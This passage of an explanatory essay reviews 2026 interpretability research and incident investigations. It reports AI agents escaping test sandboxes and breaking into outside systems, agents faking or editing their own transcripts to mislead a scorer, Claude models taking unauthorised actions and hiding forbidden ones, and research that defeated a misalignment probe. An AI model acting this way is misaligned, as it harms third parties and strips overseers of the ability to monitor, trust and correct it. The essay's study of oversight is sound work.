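The team behind circuit tracing made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. During 2026 it shifted to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

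Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models write down less of their reasoning, so developers need other ways to monitor them. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and this behaviour needs an explanation. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

These changes show that two leading teams expect partial readings to be more useful in the near future, and both teams know more about their own unpublished failures than outsiders do. The changes don't show that full understanding is impossible.

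### Transcripts and internal readings in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated together at OpenAI for six days. Henry reports that their evidence consisted of a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

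The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful but minor fakery in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. Readings of the model's internals might have helped check the transcripts, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

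Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of these words in either. As far as the published evidence shows, the investigators relied on transcripts. However, Henry builds probes and so has an interest in this conclusion, and the investigators may have tried interpretability methods without reporting them. OpenAI says its usual monitoring of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, so this simpler method might have been enough to prevent it.

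Anthropic's interpretability researchers worked on the company's investigations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. AISI reported another case, in which it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. All the models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards.

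Anthropic blamed poor operational security, the models' tendency to reason their way to convenient conclusions, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Lindsey writes that investigations of such behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a transcript may not record. Finding out requires access to the model and suitable tools that are ready to use.

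### How much weight reviewers give internal evidence

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

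The review suggests that internal evidence can't yet support a safety case by itself, although it may add to one. If readings of a model's internals could establish that it had no dangerous aims, reviewers could rely on them however capable the model was, whereas the argument that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous gets weaker with every new model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not independently test any readings of the model's internals. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

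### The 2027 goal and what nobody has measured

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Checking whether a developer has reached it would require a list of the model's problems, the share that the tools found, and the number of false alarms. No one has a complete list of the problems that arise naturally in a model.

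The tools fall well short of the goal when tested on planted flaws. In the auditing game, agents that used the natural language autoencoder without the training data found the hidden objective at most 15% of the time. Detection works better when someone already knows what to look for, as with probes for reward hacking. But the goal covers "most model problems", which presumably includes problems nobody has thought of, and the evidence is weakest for those.

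No one appears to have measured how much of an agent's behaviour these methods explain over long runs. The tasks in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark end in a short answer, whereas an agent can work for hours and make its decisive choice in a single step. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which include long reasoning and the actions of agents. To measure coverage, researchers could pick runs at random, identify the important decisions, and explain each one before running any tests. They could then rerun the agent from each decision with the relevant activations changed and count how often it acted as predicted, including failed explanations in the total.

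Nobody knows how reliable internal readings would be against a capable model that tried to evade them. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, but they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. A model that only suspects someone is reading its activations has neither, and whether it could still evade detection is an open question. For training data, no published figure gives the share of a commercial model's habits that its developer can trace to particular examples.
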